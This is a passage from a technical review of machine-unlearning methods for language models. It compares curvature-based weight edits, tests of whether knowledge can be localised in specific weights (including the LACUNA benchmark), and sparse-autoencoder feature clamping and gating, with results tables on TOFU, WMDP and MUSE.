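| WMDP, GD | 47.7 | 50.2 | 38.1 | 35.1 |
| WMDP, IHL | 47.2 | 48.8 | 51.0 | 41.4 |

ReGLU had the best average in every row, but the size of its lead depended heavily on the loss. With GD on Phi-1.5B, it scored −7.3 against FILA's −7.5, a negligible difference, and FILA did better when the forget set was 5 percent of the authors. With IHL, its lead on TOFU was large. On the cybersecurity questions with GD, VILA reached 26.9 percent and ReGLU 28.4 percent.

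Replacing single-weight scores should help with any training loss if those scores are the main obstacle, but the ablations suggest other causes too. On WMDP with GD, average accuracy fell from 47.7 percent to 39.9 percent with the new starting point alone and to 40.4 percent with the penalty alone. An ordinary adapter with the penalty did nearly as well as one that started from the chosen directions without it.

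Xiao and colleagues infer superposition from earlier work and from the weaker performance of Fisher-based methods. They did not count features or measure how many share a weight, so ReGLU's results do not test whether superposition is the cause. ReGLU's approach would also help if the features were perpendicular but rotated relative to the weight axes, a case with no superposition.

The paper's closest measurement is how nearly perpendicular the adapter's output directions are to the retain set's main directions, with a maximum score of 1. ReGLU scored 0.87, VILA 0.82 and FILA 0.70. Without the penalty, ReGLU scored 0.82, no better than VILA, which relies on single-weight scores. These figures don't fit the paper's formula, which averages squared cosines over 128 perpendicular directions. Those squares add up to at most 1, so no method could score below 0.99.

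### K-FAC with a chosen forget set

ReGLU uses only activations, so it does not measure how much a change in a layer's output affects the model's predictions. K-FAC accounts for this effect through G. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) combine K-FAC curvature from the retain set with a gradient from the forget set. Their method, K-FADE, changes the weights at each step in proportion to R⁻¹b, where R is now the retain curvature and b is the gradient of the forget loss. Among all small steps that change the model's predictions on the retain set by the same amount, this one raises the forget loss the most.

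Suppose the forget loss has slopes of 3 and 1 along two directions, and the retain loss has curvatures of 9 and 0.1 along them. Dividing each slope by the curvature gives a step of 3/9 = 0.33 along the first direction and 1/0.1 = 10 along the second. Plain gradient ascent would move three times as far along the first direction as along the second, even though moving along the first does more harm to the retained knowledge.

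Overlap still limits removal even when the curvature estimates are good. In the three-key example, a K-FADE step that erases B runs along B's direction, so A and C still lose a quarter each. If C appears in only one of every 1,000 retained inputs, the step leaves A almost unchanged but moves C's value by nearly its full length. Rare knowledge is therefore as vulnerable as it was with single-weight scores.

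McKinney and colleagues compared the two kinds of curvature by running the same one-step method on the small model Phi-1.5 and changing only the curvature estimate. The forget set was 10 percent of TOFU's authors. K-FAC and a refined version of it, EK-FAC, did about equally well. The diagonal estimate did much worse, because it achieved good forgetting only by substantially degrading the retained predictions and the model's general usefulness.

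This is better evidence against single-weight scores than any comparison between rival methods, because nothing else differed. But it comes from one small model and one benchmark of shallow knowledge, and the diagonal version rescaled every weight's change instead of selecting a few weights. Diagonal scores remain common. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses them on the grounds that the full Hessian is infeasible for large language models. K-FAC avoids this problem because its memory use grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

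On WMDP, K-FADE roughly matched RMU. It lowered Zephyr-7B's biosecurity score from 64.3 to 30.1 percent and its MMLU score from 58.4 to 57.2, while RMU reached 30.4 and 57.5. K-FADE changed unrelated behaviour less. On 30,000 everyday instructions, the model's predictions changed by an average KL divergence of 0.029 per token, compared with 0.053 for RMU. The largest changes came on texts about cell biology, virology and genetics, where the model sometimes produced gibberish.

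The same weakness appears on TOFU with closely related knowledge. With 10 percent of the authors as the forget set, K-FADE made Llama-2-7B hard to distinguish from a retrained model on the forgotten authors (p = 0.85). The overlap between its answers and the correct ones was 0.90 for real authors, close to the retrained model's 0.92, but only 0.52 for the invented authors it was supposed to remember, compared with 0.98 for the retrained model.

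### Keeping edits in flat directions

K-FAC can also restrict the directions an edit may take. *CrispEdit* (2026) allows changes only along components with low curvature on the knowledge to be kept. It proves that AlphaEdit and similar methods, which require that retained inputs do not activate the edit at all, are a stricter special case. K-FAC also allows edits that retained inputs activate, if the resulting change in outputs hardly affects the loss. An edit may therefore still be possible even when retained keys span the whole input space. Such an edit changes the layer's outputs for those keys, so it is safe only as long as later layers make little use of the change.

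*CurvDelta* (Xiao, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with ReGLU, applies the idea to unlearning. It computes A and G on the retain set, excludes the leading eigenvectors of both, and restricts every weight change to the remaining input and output directions. Merullo and colleagues delete what the model has stored in flat directions, whereas CurvDelta uses those directions for new changes that raise the loss on the forget set.

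The table shows results with one unlearning loss on two benchmarks. The TOFU results are for Llama-3.1-8B with a 10 percent forget set. The MUSE results are for Llama-2-7B, and MUSE tests the removal of copyrighted text, in this case the Harry Potter books. Forget quality is the same logarithm as before, and the MUSE scores measure overlap with the original text or the correct answers.

| Method | TOFU forget quality | TOFU general usefulness | MUSE text recited | MUSE knowledge kept |
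|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | −26.8 | 62.7 | 99.7 | 69.1 |
| Retrained | – | 64.6 | 14.2 | 68.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | −1.4 | 38.9 | 23.3 | 46.8 |
| CrispEdit | −1.9 | 42.0 | 14.3 | 53.8 |
| VILA | −8.4 | 66.8 | 29.8 | 59.0 |
| CurvDelta | −1.1 | 63.2 | 11.6 | 55.8 |

On TOFU, the model forgot slightly more with CurvDelta than with ordinary fine-tuning and lost none of its general usefulness, while fine-tuning lost more than a third. To check that flatness was responsible, the researchers repeated the experiment on a 3-billion-parameter model, replacing the flat directions with an equal number of sharp or random ones. At the highest learning rate, both replacements reduced the model's usefulness and still made it forget less than the flat directions did. CurvDelta's advantage over CrispEdit likely has another cause. CrispEdit projects each gradient into the flat space, but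 the optimizer then rescales the gradient, which moves the update partly out of that space. Applying CrispEdit's projection method to CurvDelta's directions gave worse results than CurvDelta.

On MUSE, CurvDelta removed verbatim text well but also lost about a fifth of the knowledge it should have kept. VILA kept slightly more of that knowledge but reproduced far more of the verbatim text. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves that if the forget and retain gradients conflict strongly along a direction, any sufficiently small step along it that improves one objective worsens the other. This may help explain such losses. A better curvature estimate can steer an edit towards directions with less conflict, but the edit can avoid conflict entirely only if the forget set also depends on directions that the retain set does not depend on.

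## Whether unlearning methods change the weights that hold the knowledge

The case for editing selected weights depends on two claims: that a piece of knowledge sits in particular weights of the trained model, and that a score computed after training, such as a Fisher ratio, can identify those weights. If the knowledge is spread over most of the network, no selection of weights can isolate it, but if it sits in a limited set that current scores miss, a better score could make single-weight editing work.

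Experiments that measure only a model's answers cannot show whether an edit changed the weights that stored the knowledge. Even a successful edit may stop the model from giving an answer without changing those weights.

### Why attribution scores cannot check themselves

Attribution methods score each weight, neuron or layer by how much it contributes to an output. Boglioni and colleagues point out that it is circular to treat the top-scoring weights as the true location of a fact and then check whether an unlearning method changes them. This check measures only whether the two methods select the same weights. If both tend to select neurons that are strongly active on the forget set, their selections will match whether or not those neurons store the fact.

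Repeating a localization method doesn't show whether it finds the weights that hold the knowledge either, because a method with a systematic error can give the same wrong result each time. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) ran one method with several random seeds and found that more than three quarters of the selected modules came from the same layers each time.

To check independently whether a method has found the weights that hold a piece of knowledge, researchers need to test it on knowledge whose location they fixed in advance. Before such checks existed, they usually edited the weights a method had selected and took a change in the model's answer as confirmation that the knowledge was stored there.

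### Early tests on facts and memorized text

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) showed that this confirmation is weak. They studied causal tracing, whose results had guided the choice of layers for ROME. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "Paris" in "Paris is located in", so that the model no longer gives the right answer. It then restores the original activations at a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the answer's probability returns.

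In GPT-J, the size of a layer's tracing effect barely predicted how well editing that layer worked, though it should have if tracing shows where a fact is stored. Across 652 facts, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at the layer ROME usually edits and close to zero in most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect explained another 0.1 percent.

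ROME's average editing score was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 percent of the variation.

They suggest that information builds up from layer to layer, so an edit at one layer can override what another layer contributes. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, found something similar in Llama 3 8B. After an AlphaEdit edit, the model gave the new answer to every plain question, but it gave the old answer in 72.5 percent of cases when a Wikipedia summary of that answer came before the question. The test set contained only cases selected for being prone to this reversal, so the figure overstates how common it is. Xie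 and colleagues traced the old answers to attention heads in later layers, whereas AlphaEdit changes MLP layers.

Hase and colleagues tested whole layers, and causal tracing follows activations, so their results provide little evidence about individual weights. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) trained a model to memorize one new sentence while updating only the outgoing weights of a random 0.1 or 1 percent of its MLP neurons. They then tested whether five localization methods could find those neurons, using a fresh copy of the model for each sentence.

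All five methods did far better than chance. One of them, Hard Concrete, learns which neurons to keep by switching many on and off together. When 0.1 percent of the neurons in GPT2-XL were trained, Hard Concrete ranked 68 percent of those neurons in its top 0.5 percent. Switching off one neuron at a time and ranking the neurons by the rise in loss placed only 32 percent there. The two methods were nearly equal on the smallest GPT-2, but the gap on GPT2-XL suggests that scores that ignore interactions, such as diagonal Fisher scores, may be unreliable.

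Chang and colleagues also tried to locate passages that models had memorized in ordinary training, whose true location is unknown. In Pythia-6.9B, they switched off the 0.5 percent of neurons that Hard Concrete selected for one passage. Accuracy fell by 57.7 percentage points on that passage and by 14.7 points on other memorized passages. Switching off random neurons lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. In GPT2-XL, removing the neurons selected for one mailing address also impaired the model's recall of other addresses. The experiment does not show whether the method failed to separate the neurons for related passages or the model stores those passages in shared neurons.

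### Editing the right place against editing a random one

Finding the right weights is useful only if editing them works better than editing other weights. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, 2025) tested this on TOFU with a forget set of 10 percent of its authors. They let negative preference optimization change only the outgoing weights of 10 percent of MLP neurons, chosen either by a localization method or at random. Their main measure runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model forgets more for a given loss of retained knowledge.

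| Neurons chosen by | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| Activation strength | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 |

MemFlex compares gradients on the forget and retain data. WAGLE scores individual weights using their size and the same two gradients, with the average retain curvature as a scaling constant. Lee and colleagues adapted both methods to score neurons. Because this could have put the methods at a disadvantage, they also ran WAGLE on individual weights, where it scored 0.532, against 0.536 for a random selection. This comparison was unlikely to show a large difference, because each selection covered 80 percent of the weights, so about 80 percent of the weights in one would also be in the other.

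The methods might have failed because they chose the wrong neurons. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues controlled where the model stored the knowledge. They trained a model on the retained authors using all its weights, then taught it the forget set by updating only the outgoing weights of a random 10 percent of neurons. They then ran unlearning on either those neurons or a different random 10 percent.

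Knowing where the knowledge was stored made no detectable difference to unlearning, with every p-value above 0.3 across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures. With negative preference optimization on Llama, the score was 0.619 for the correct neurons and 0.625 for random ones. Lee and colleagues then trained the selected weights to reproduce the MLP outputs of a model that had never seen the forget set. The random neurons reproduced these outputs about as well as the correct ones.

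Their measures depend only on the model's outputs, and they did not test whether the knowledge returned after further training. Training on the retained authors had also updated all the weights, including the ones that later stored the forget set, so editing the correct neurons did not especially protect the knowledge the model should keep.

Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, also found that locating knowledge did not reliably show where to edit to remove it. They trained synthetic facts into known sets of parameters, and a score identified the location almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.981 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). But the storage location was the better place to edit for only 17 of 36 targets, about what would be expected by chance. Training a low-rank adapter gave the better result for 35 of the 36.

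### LACUNA: personal data in known weights

LACUNA, the benchmark by Boglioni and colleagues, sets which individual weights hold particular knowledge. It divides 1,200 invented people, with details such as email addresses and phone numbers, into six groups and assigns each group its own random 5 percent of the eligible weights, with no overlap. The eligible weights exclude the input embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two layers of the network.

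Boglioni and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model so that text about a person updated only the weights assigned to that person's group. Ordinary text, mixed in throughout training, updated all the weights. Three of the six groups supplied the forget set, so its knowledge entered through 15 percent of the eligible weights. The other three supplied the retain set. Both models kept most of their general ability and memorized information about enough people for the tests.

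Localization precision is an AUC, the probability that a random weight from the forget groups scores higher than a random weight from elsewhere. A weight's score measures how much unlearning changed it, or how far unlearning reversed the change made when the model learned the personal data. Boglioni and colleagues computed several such scores and reported the highest AUC for each method.

They tested MemFlex; AlphaEdit, which projects edits away from retained knowledge; and SimNPO, a simpler form of negative preference optimization that needs no copy of the original model. Their reference method, OracleGrad, receives the list of forget-group weights and changes only those, using gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set. The table shows the results for email addresses. The first two columns of figures give the share of answer tokens the model got right.

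| Model and method | Forget set (%) | Retain set (%) | Change in MMLU (points) | Localization precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 58.8 | +0.1 | 0.500 |
| 1B, MemFlex | 36.8 | 98.0 | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| 1B, SimNPO | 17.7 | 100 | −1.8 | 0.515 |
| 1B, OracleGrad | 1.6 | 100 | −1.2 | 0.915 |
| 7B, AlphaEdit | 37.1 | 69.2 | +0.2 | 0.500 |
| 7B, MemFlex | 1.6 | 100 | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| 7B, SimNPO | 9.8 | 100 | −28.8 | 0.512 |
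| 7B, OracleGrad | 1.6 | 100 | −1.5 | 0.911 |

SimNPO removed most of the addresses from the 1B model while changing weights almost indiscriminately. Its precision was slightly better than chance, at 0.515, and rose to 0.519 when the weights of the retained groups also counted as correct. We would expect about the same figures if SimNPO changed the weights of the forget set and the retained groups equally, so its small advantage over chance is not specific to the forget set.

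On the 7B model, SimNPO lowered MMLU by 25 to 31 points, depending on the kind of personal data, while OracleGrad never lowered it by more than 1.5 points. After MemFlex, the model's probability of producing a whole retained answer was close to zero, compared with 99.9 percent after OracleGrad. The two methods look equally good in the 7B token counts because the correct token was still the model's top choice at each step.

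Boglioni and colleagues then tested whether the forgotten data would return. They fine-tuned each edited model on other people's details and asked about the 100 forgotten people, counting a leak if any of 200 attempts produced the right answer. For email addresses, AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a large share of the forget set, SimNPO leaked less, and OracleGrad leaked least. In the 7B model, the addresses that returned after OracleGrad were largely ones that also returned after SimNPO, so some people may be harder to forget.

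The pattern did not hold for every kind of data. With phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did, even though SimNPO's precision was near chance. The 7B model leaked no phone numbers after unlearning with MemFlex, and the 7B models generally leaked less than the 1B models. The attack was also mild, because it trained only small adapters in the last two layers. Precise editing may therefore help prevent relearning, but these results do not show that it is necessary.

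It is also unclear how much of OracleGrad's success comes from knowing the location. Besides having the list of weights, OracleGrad differs from SimNPO in its training objective and in how many weights it may change. Running OracleGrad on an equally large random set of other weights would isolate the effect of location, but Boglioni and colleagues report no such test. Lee and colleagues made that comparison and found no benefit from knowing the location, but they did not test relearning. Nobody has yet combined the comparison with a relearning test, so knowing the location may matter for durable removal but hardly at all for changing the answers.

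### Why the methods miss the planted weights

None of the methods in LACUNA selects weights by Fisher information, so the results do not directly test SSD or FILA, but there is reason to expect low precision from both. Under K-FAC's assumption that inputs and output gradients are independent, a weight's Fisher value is the average squared output gradient for its row times the average squared input for its column. Two weights with similar row and column averages therefore get similar scores even if only one of them learned the personal data, so the scores would not show which weights a random mask had selected.

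The same reasoning applies to SimNPO. Its gradient updates every weight that can make the answer less likely, whether or not that weight encodes the answer. Boglioni and colleagues note that there are many ways to satisfy an unlearning objective.

Some methods succeed on LACUNA even though they cannot match the mask. Qian and colleagues selected whole columns of MLP matrices, scoring each by the forgetting the unlearning update was predicted to cause minus the expected damage. Every such column in LACUNA contains close to 15 percent forget-group weights, so no choice of columns can target them. Their method still balanced forgetting and damage better on average than three rival selection methods under both negative preference optimization and SimNPO, though several rivals did better under a third objective. The best weights to edit also depended on the objective. On a version of TOFU, the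 weights chosen for negative preference optimization and those chosen for SimNPO had a Jaccard overlap of only about 14 percent.

### What planted knowledge implies for the superposition argument

The weights that OracleGrad changed had been through the model's original training, and training on ordinary text kept updating them while the model learned the personal profiles, so they were not reserved for personal data. OracleGrad still removed the profiles with little loss of general ability, so a weight's other uses do not by themselves prevent selective removal.

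This result does not support methods that delete the highest-scoring weights. OracleGrad trains tens or hundreds of millions of weights together, with a term that protects the retain set. In effect, it searches for a good direction within the permitted weights. LACUNA also keeps the forgotten and retained people in separate weights, and its forget and retain questions always concern different kinds of data. Boglioni and colleagues designed the questions this way because some methods unlearned poorly when both sets concerned the same kind. The knowledge most at risk of collateral damage was therefore unusually easy to protect.

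Editing single weights can remove knowledge when training has confined it to known weights. In ordinary models, success depends on how training distributes the knowledge and whether anyone can find it afterwards.

Planted knowledge probably differs from natural knowledge in both respects. A random mask scatters knowledge without regard to neurons or directions, which may make it harder to find than natural knowledge. But the mask has a sharp boundary, which there is no reason to expect from ordinary training. With masks of 1 or 2 percent, neither model memorized enough to be useful, and models trained without masks memorized more than models trained with 5 percent masks. A model that can use all its weights may well spread the same facts more widely.

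Some evidence suggests that ordinary training leaves knowledge in identifiable places. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, searched two open models for parameter vectors that encode a specific concept, by checking which words each vector promotes, and found hundreds. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors, but deleting the vectors removed the associated knowledge. Their benchmark includes only concepts for which they found such a vector, so it cannot show how many concepts have one. Better localization may also help in practice. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization*, retrained only the weights judged critical to the data to be forgotten, and report a better trade-off between unlearning and accuracy than earlier methods.

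Knowledge that a model acquired late and narrowly seems easier to isolate. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) measured how much unlearning affected text close to the forget set. Negative preference optimization and SimNPO were fairly selective on MUSE, where fine-tuning had recently added both the target text and the neighbouring text. They affected neighbouring text much more on WMDP, where the model had learned the hazardous material throughout its main training. On Qwen3-32B, every method with a measurable effect affected neighbouring text at least as much as the target. Because the paper measured effects on text, it does not show which weights were responsible.

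LACUNA's personal data resembles the MUSE case more than the WMDP one because the models learned it in a short extra stage of training. Boglioni and colleagues themselves caution that memories in ordinary models may not be very localized, and they suggest confining sensitive data to chosen weights while the model is learning it.

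## Switching off dictionary features while the model runs

An editor can act on a model's activations instead of looking for the weights that store some knowledge. A sparse autoencoder provides a list of directions that can be switched off, usually many more than the layer has neurons. The edit then depends on whether these directions separate the knowledge from everything else, rather than on where the model stores it.

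### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder turns a layer's activations x into a longer list f:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

Each entry of f is the strength of one dictionary feature. For a layer with 2,048 dimensions, the list might have 65,536 entries, most of them zero on any given input. The decoder then rebuilds the activations from the list:

x̂ = Df + c

Column i of D is the direction of feature i, so x̂ is a weighted sum of the active features' directions plus a constant. Researchers keep the language model fixed and train the autoencoder on its activations to minimize

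‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives this general form. S is a penalty on active features, often the sum of the entries of f. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction less accurate.

The three keys 120 degrees apart illustrate how dictionary features might avoid the problem of shared neurons. If the encoder measures the activations along A, B and C, the ReLU sets negative readings to zero, so each key gets its own entry even though the layer has only two neurons. Setting B's entry to zero then amounts to subtracting B only where its reading is positive, which leaves A and C intact as long as the keys rarely occur together.

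### From a dictionary to a removal

To remove some knowledge, researchers run forget text and retain text through the model and record how active each dictionary feature is on both. They select features that are active on the forget text and rarely active on the retain text. Whenever the model runs, an added module encodes one layer's activations into features, changes the values of the selected features, and passes the result to the remaining layers. It can set a value to zero, scale it down, or clamp it at a fixed number, often a negative one.

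The module can pass on the decoder's full output, but this replaces the original activations with an imperfect copy on every input. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) found that using the copy at one layer of Gemma 2 2B raised the loss on web text by 0.86, even with no features switched off. This increase divides the typical probability of the correct next token by about 2.4.

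The alternative is to keep the original activations and add only the change in the selected features. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji, 2026) uses this method because full reconstruction harmed performance on retained text. The part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct stays unchanged, so any target knowledge in it survives.

### The first test on hazardous biology

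Farrell and colleagues tried the method on WMDP's biology questions with two instruction-tuned Gemma models of about 2 billion parameters each. They used only questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the four options. For the older model, this left 172 of 1,273 questions.

The first feature tested was active on text about evolution, mutation and natural selection, with a strength of up to about 11. On a question about why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people, the model gave the correct answer a probability above 0.99. Setting the feature to zero made no noticeable difference, and clamping it to −5 made very little. Between −10 and −15 the probability of the correct answer began to fall, and by about −20 the model gave a wrong answer a probability above 0.99. It now failed on 19 of the 24 orderings of the answer choices. Clamping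 the feature to values as low as −30 did not reduce performance on unrelated MMLU questions.

Setting features to zero may fail because other features, or the part of the activations that the dictionary doesn't reconstruct, carry the same information. Clamping features to negative values does work, but it can hardly be called removal. The encoder never produces negative values, so a strong negative clamp can push the activations into a region that doesn't occur in normal use. The clamped model also became confident in a wrong answer, whereas losing the knowledge would have left it guessing.

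Negative clamping also makes overlap between features a problem again. In the three-key example, clamping B to −20 adds −20 times B's direction, which raises the reading along A by 10. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so clamping one feature to −100 shifts the reading of an unrelated feature by about 2.

To remove more of the knowledge, Farrell and colleagues clamped many features at once in Gemma 2 2B. They discarded every feature active on more than 1 percent of Wikipedia tokens, ranked the rest by how often they were active on the forget text, and clamped the top 10, 20 or 50. This removed roughly as much of the knowledge as RMU did. The clamped model did worse than the RMU model on unrelated MMLU questions, although its loss on web text rose less. They concluded that the side effects were similar to RMU's or larger.

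The biology scores are also an imperfect measure of knowledge. For 39 of the 172 questions, the older model chose the correct answer in every ordering of the answer choices even when the prompt omitted the question.

### Acting only on flagged inputs

Two studies from 2025 still clamped features, but only under certain conditions. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions on the base model of Gemma 2 2B. Clamp Prime sets each of five features to −300 only where its activation exceeds a small threshold. Refusal Clamp sets a feature labelled as related to refusal to −500 when any of ten other features exceeds the threshold.

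| Method | WMDP biology (%) | Four MMLU subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.6 | 57.1 |
| RMU | 31.5 | 58.3 |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9 | 55.2 |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2 | 53.5 |

Both versions removed slightly more knowledge than RMU but lowered scores on the MMLU subjects by 2 to 4 points, while RMU did not lower them at all. They had an advantage because Khoriaty and colleagues chose features by comparing hazardous biology with harmless biology, while RMU's retain set was general Wikipedia text. Even so, the five features of Clamp Prime have labels such as "references to viral RNA and its properties" and "terms related to viral infections", which describe virology as a whole.

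Refusal Clamp removed the most by changing a refusal feature that has nothing to do with biology. Pushing this feature far below zero should, if anything, make the model less likely to refuse. The biology features probably only detect the topic, and the clamp then disrupts whatever the model would otherwise have output.

Muhamed and colleagues made the detector explicit in Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG). They score each feature by its average squared activation on the forget set divided by that on the retain set. This is SSD's ratio applied to dictionary features, since under a simple noise model the average squared activation is proportional to the Fisher information of the feature's decoder weights. They then take the 5 percent of features with the highest ratios and keep those most active on the forget set. Filtering by activity avoids SSD's weakness of selecting units that hardly matter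 to either set.

DSG then measures the share of tokens in a prompt on which at least one selected feature is active. Its threshold for this share is set so that only 5 percent of retain texts exceed it. If the prompt exceeds the threshold, DSG clamps all the selected features on every token, and otherwise it changes nothing.

In the test on Gemma 2 2B, DSG left 29.6 percent of the biosecurity answers correct, compared with 50.0 percent for RMU, 59.2 percent for Farrell and colleagues' method and 99.4 percent for SSD. At these settings, all four methods kept at least 99 percent of the score on the chosen MMLU questions.

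Muhamed and colleagues also ran their selected features without the gate, which helps to separate the effect of feature selection from that of the gate. When they clamped the features on every input, biosecurity scores were 8 percent lower on average than with the earlier selection, at a similar MMLU score, so better selection helped somewhat. Without the gate, clamps stronger than −100 removed the hazardous knowledge but also damaged MMLU. With the gate, MMLU stayed above 99 percent under the same clamps.

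The gate may be detecting biology in general. In another experiment, the researchers used no forget data and instead searched the features' automatically generated descriptions for "Biology". The resulting guardrail still beat RMU. The MMLU questions in this test, like those in the two earlier studies, covered history, geography, computer science and human aging, so a method that disabled all knowledge of virology would lose almost nothing on them.

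MUSE is a harder test because its retain texts resemble its forget texts. In one part, the forget set is the Harry Potter books and the retain set is a fan encyclopedia about them. DSG lowered the score for knowledge of the forget set from 33.9 to 1.8, while the score for the retain set rose from 35.3 to 37.1. In the news part, where both sets are BBC articles, the forget score fell from 29.5 to 0.4 and the retain score from 26.8 to 25.7. So a gate can sometimes separate closely related texts. DSG was less effective against word-for-word recall, which fell by about 44 percent in both cases.

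Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, gave up editing features and used them only for detection. Their method, ARIA, records how often each feature is active, its highest activation, and its highest activation in the first 64 tokens of the response. A linear classifier uses these figures to detect whether the model is drawing on material it is meant to forget. If so, ARIA replaces the response with "I don't know".

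On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, ARIA lowered accuracy from 32.8 to 0 percent on a small DeepSeek reasoning model and from 32.2 to 0 percent on Gemma 3 1B. MMLU accuracy fell by 0.5 and 1.4 points, respectively. Neither model started far above the 25 percent expected from guessing on WMDP, and their scores fell below that level because "I don't know" counts as wrong. The WMDP score therefore measures how often ARIA blocks an answer. On TOFU, which compares a model with one that never saw the forget set, ARIA's forget quality was 0.01 percent, worse than the 1.4 to 3.7 percent scored by the four weight-based methods.

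With a detector, the model can reveal forgotten material only when the detector misses it, and can lose retained abilities only when the detector raises a false alarm. Li and colleagues traced some false alarms to features that respond to style, such as one that activates on openings like "The correct answer is", which are common in the forget set.

As with averaged importance scores, however, a low false-alarm rate does not protect rare knowledge. If half a percent of the retain prompts are about virology, a detector with a 1 percent false-alarm rate could block every virology question.

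Most of the progress since the first test seems to have come from better choices about when to intervene. Farrell and colleagues found early signs of this. They replaced the selected features' decoder directions with random ones but kept the encoder to detect when the features were active. The random directions worked just as well in the older model, but they made forgetting much weaker in Gemma 2 2B, so the original directions mattered there.

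A fixed change to a weight matrix applies to every input, so it cannot directly copy a gate, which acts only on some inputs. Comparing clamped features with edited weights therefore partly means comparing a conditional change with an unconditional one. Training can build something like a gate into the weights by using the network's own nonlinearities. Farrell and colleagues cite evidence that RMU does this to some extent, with the trained model detecting hazardous prompts and then adding a large vector that overwhelms the normal activations.

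### Larger dictionaries

If shared units cause collateral damage, a larger dictionary should reduce it by giving more features their own entry. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) tested this in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, using TOFU and dictionaries of 4K to 64K features at every layer of four models. For each author to be forgotten, they ranked features by average activation on that author minus average activation on retained authors. They then scaled down the top 50 to 500 features, most strongly where the difference was largest.

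Selectivity here is the rise in loss on the forget set divided by the rise in loss on the retain set, so 1 means equal harm. The table gives averages over layers for selectivity and for the Jaccard overlap between the features active on the two sets, counting all features that were in use.

| Model | Selectivity, 4K | Selectivity, 64K | Overlap, 4K | Overlap, 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.34 | 2.03 | 0.960 | 0.964 |
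| GPT-2 Medium | 2.55 | 3.48 | 0.902 | 0.805 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.08 | 5.52 | 0.902 | 0.801 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.08 | 6.06 | 0.944 | 0.331 |

Larger dictionaries made removal more selective in the two largest models and slightly less selective in the smallest. Hatua and colleagues suggest that larger dictionaries help only when the model contains separable structure. The overlap figures fit this explanation at the extremes, since overlap stayed at 0.96 in GPT-2 Small and fell by almost two thirds in Llama.

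Overlap explains the gains in selectivity less well elsewhere. Overlap fell by the same amount in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, but selectivity rose by about a third in one and fivefold in the other. In Llama, overlap was already 0.343 at 16K features and barely changed with more features, while selectivity rose from 4.35 to 6.06.

In Llama, the largest dictionary was more selective than the smallest but did more damage to retained authors, raising their median perplexity by 23.8 rather than 3.0. It was more selective because the rise on forgotten authors increased proportionally more, from 8.2 to 132.7. In GPT-2 Small, the largest dictionary did the least damage to retained authors but also removed the least. Comparing the dictionaries at equal levels of forgetting would show more clearly whether the larger ones are better.

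Reconstruction error may also account for some of the gains. Hatua and colleagues passed on the decoder's full output and measured both rises in loss relative to the unmodified model, so each rise includes the effect of imperfect reconstruction. They trained the dictionaries only on text about the retained authors. If reconstruction is less accurate for text about the forgotten authors, selectivity will exceed 1 even with no feature switched off.

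### Why dictionary features are imperfect units

A dictionary feature may be inactive on text that fits its description. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an example in a dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B with the same specifications as the one used in the first unlearning test. One feature was active on nearly all the words they showed that begin with S, but not on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" had absorbed the information that it begins with S. This feature pointed only slightly in the "starts with S" direction, with a cosine of 0.12, but it was about five times as active on "short" as the main feature would be. When they deleted its component in that direction, the feature no longer affected the model's ability to name the first letter.

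The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose the features "short" and "starts with S" have directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, and both are active with strength 1. Using a separate dictionary entry for each adds 2 to the penalty. A single entry along their combined direction adds only 1.41 and reconstructs the activations just as well, so training favours the merged version. Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with four features at right angles in 50 dimensions, so absorption does not depend on superposition and a wider network would not prevent it.

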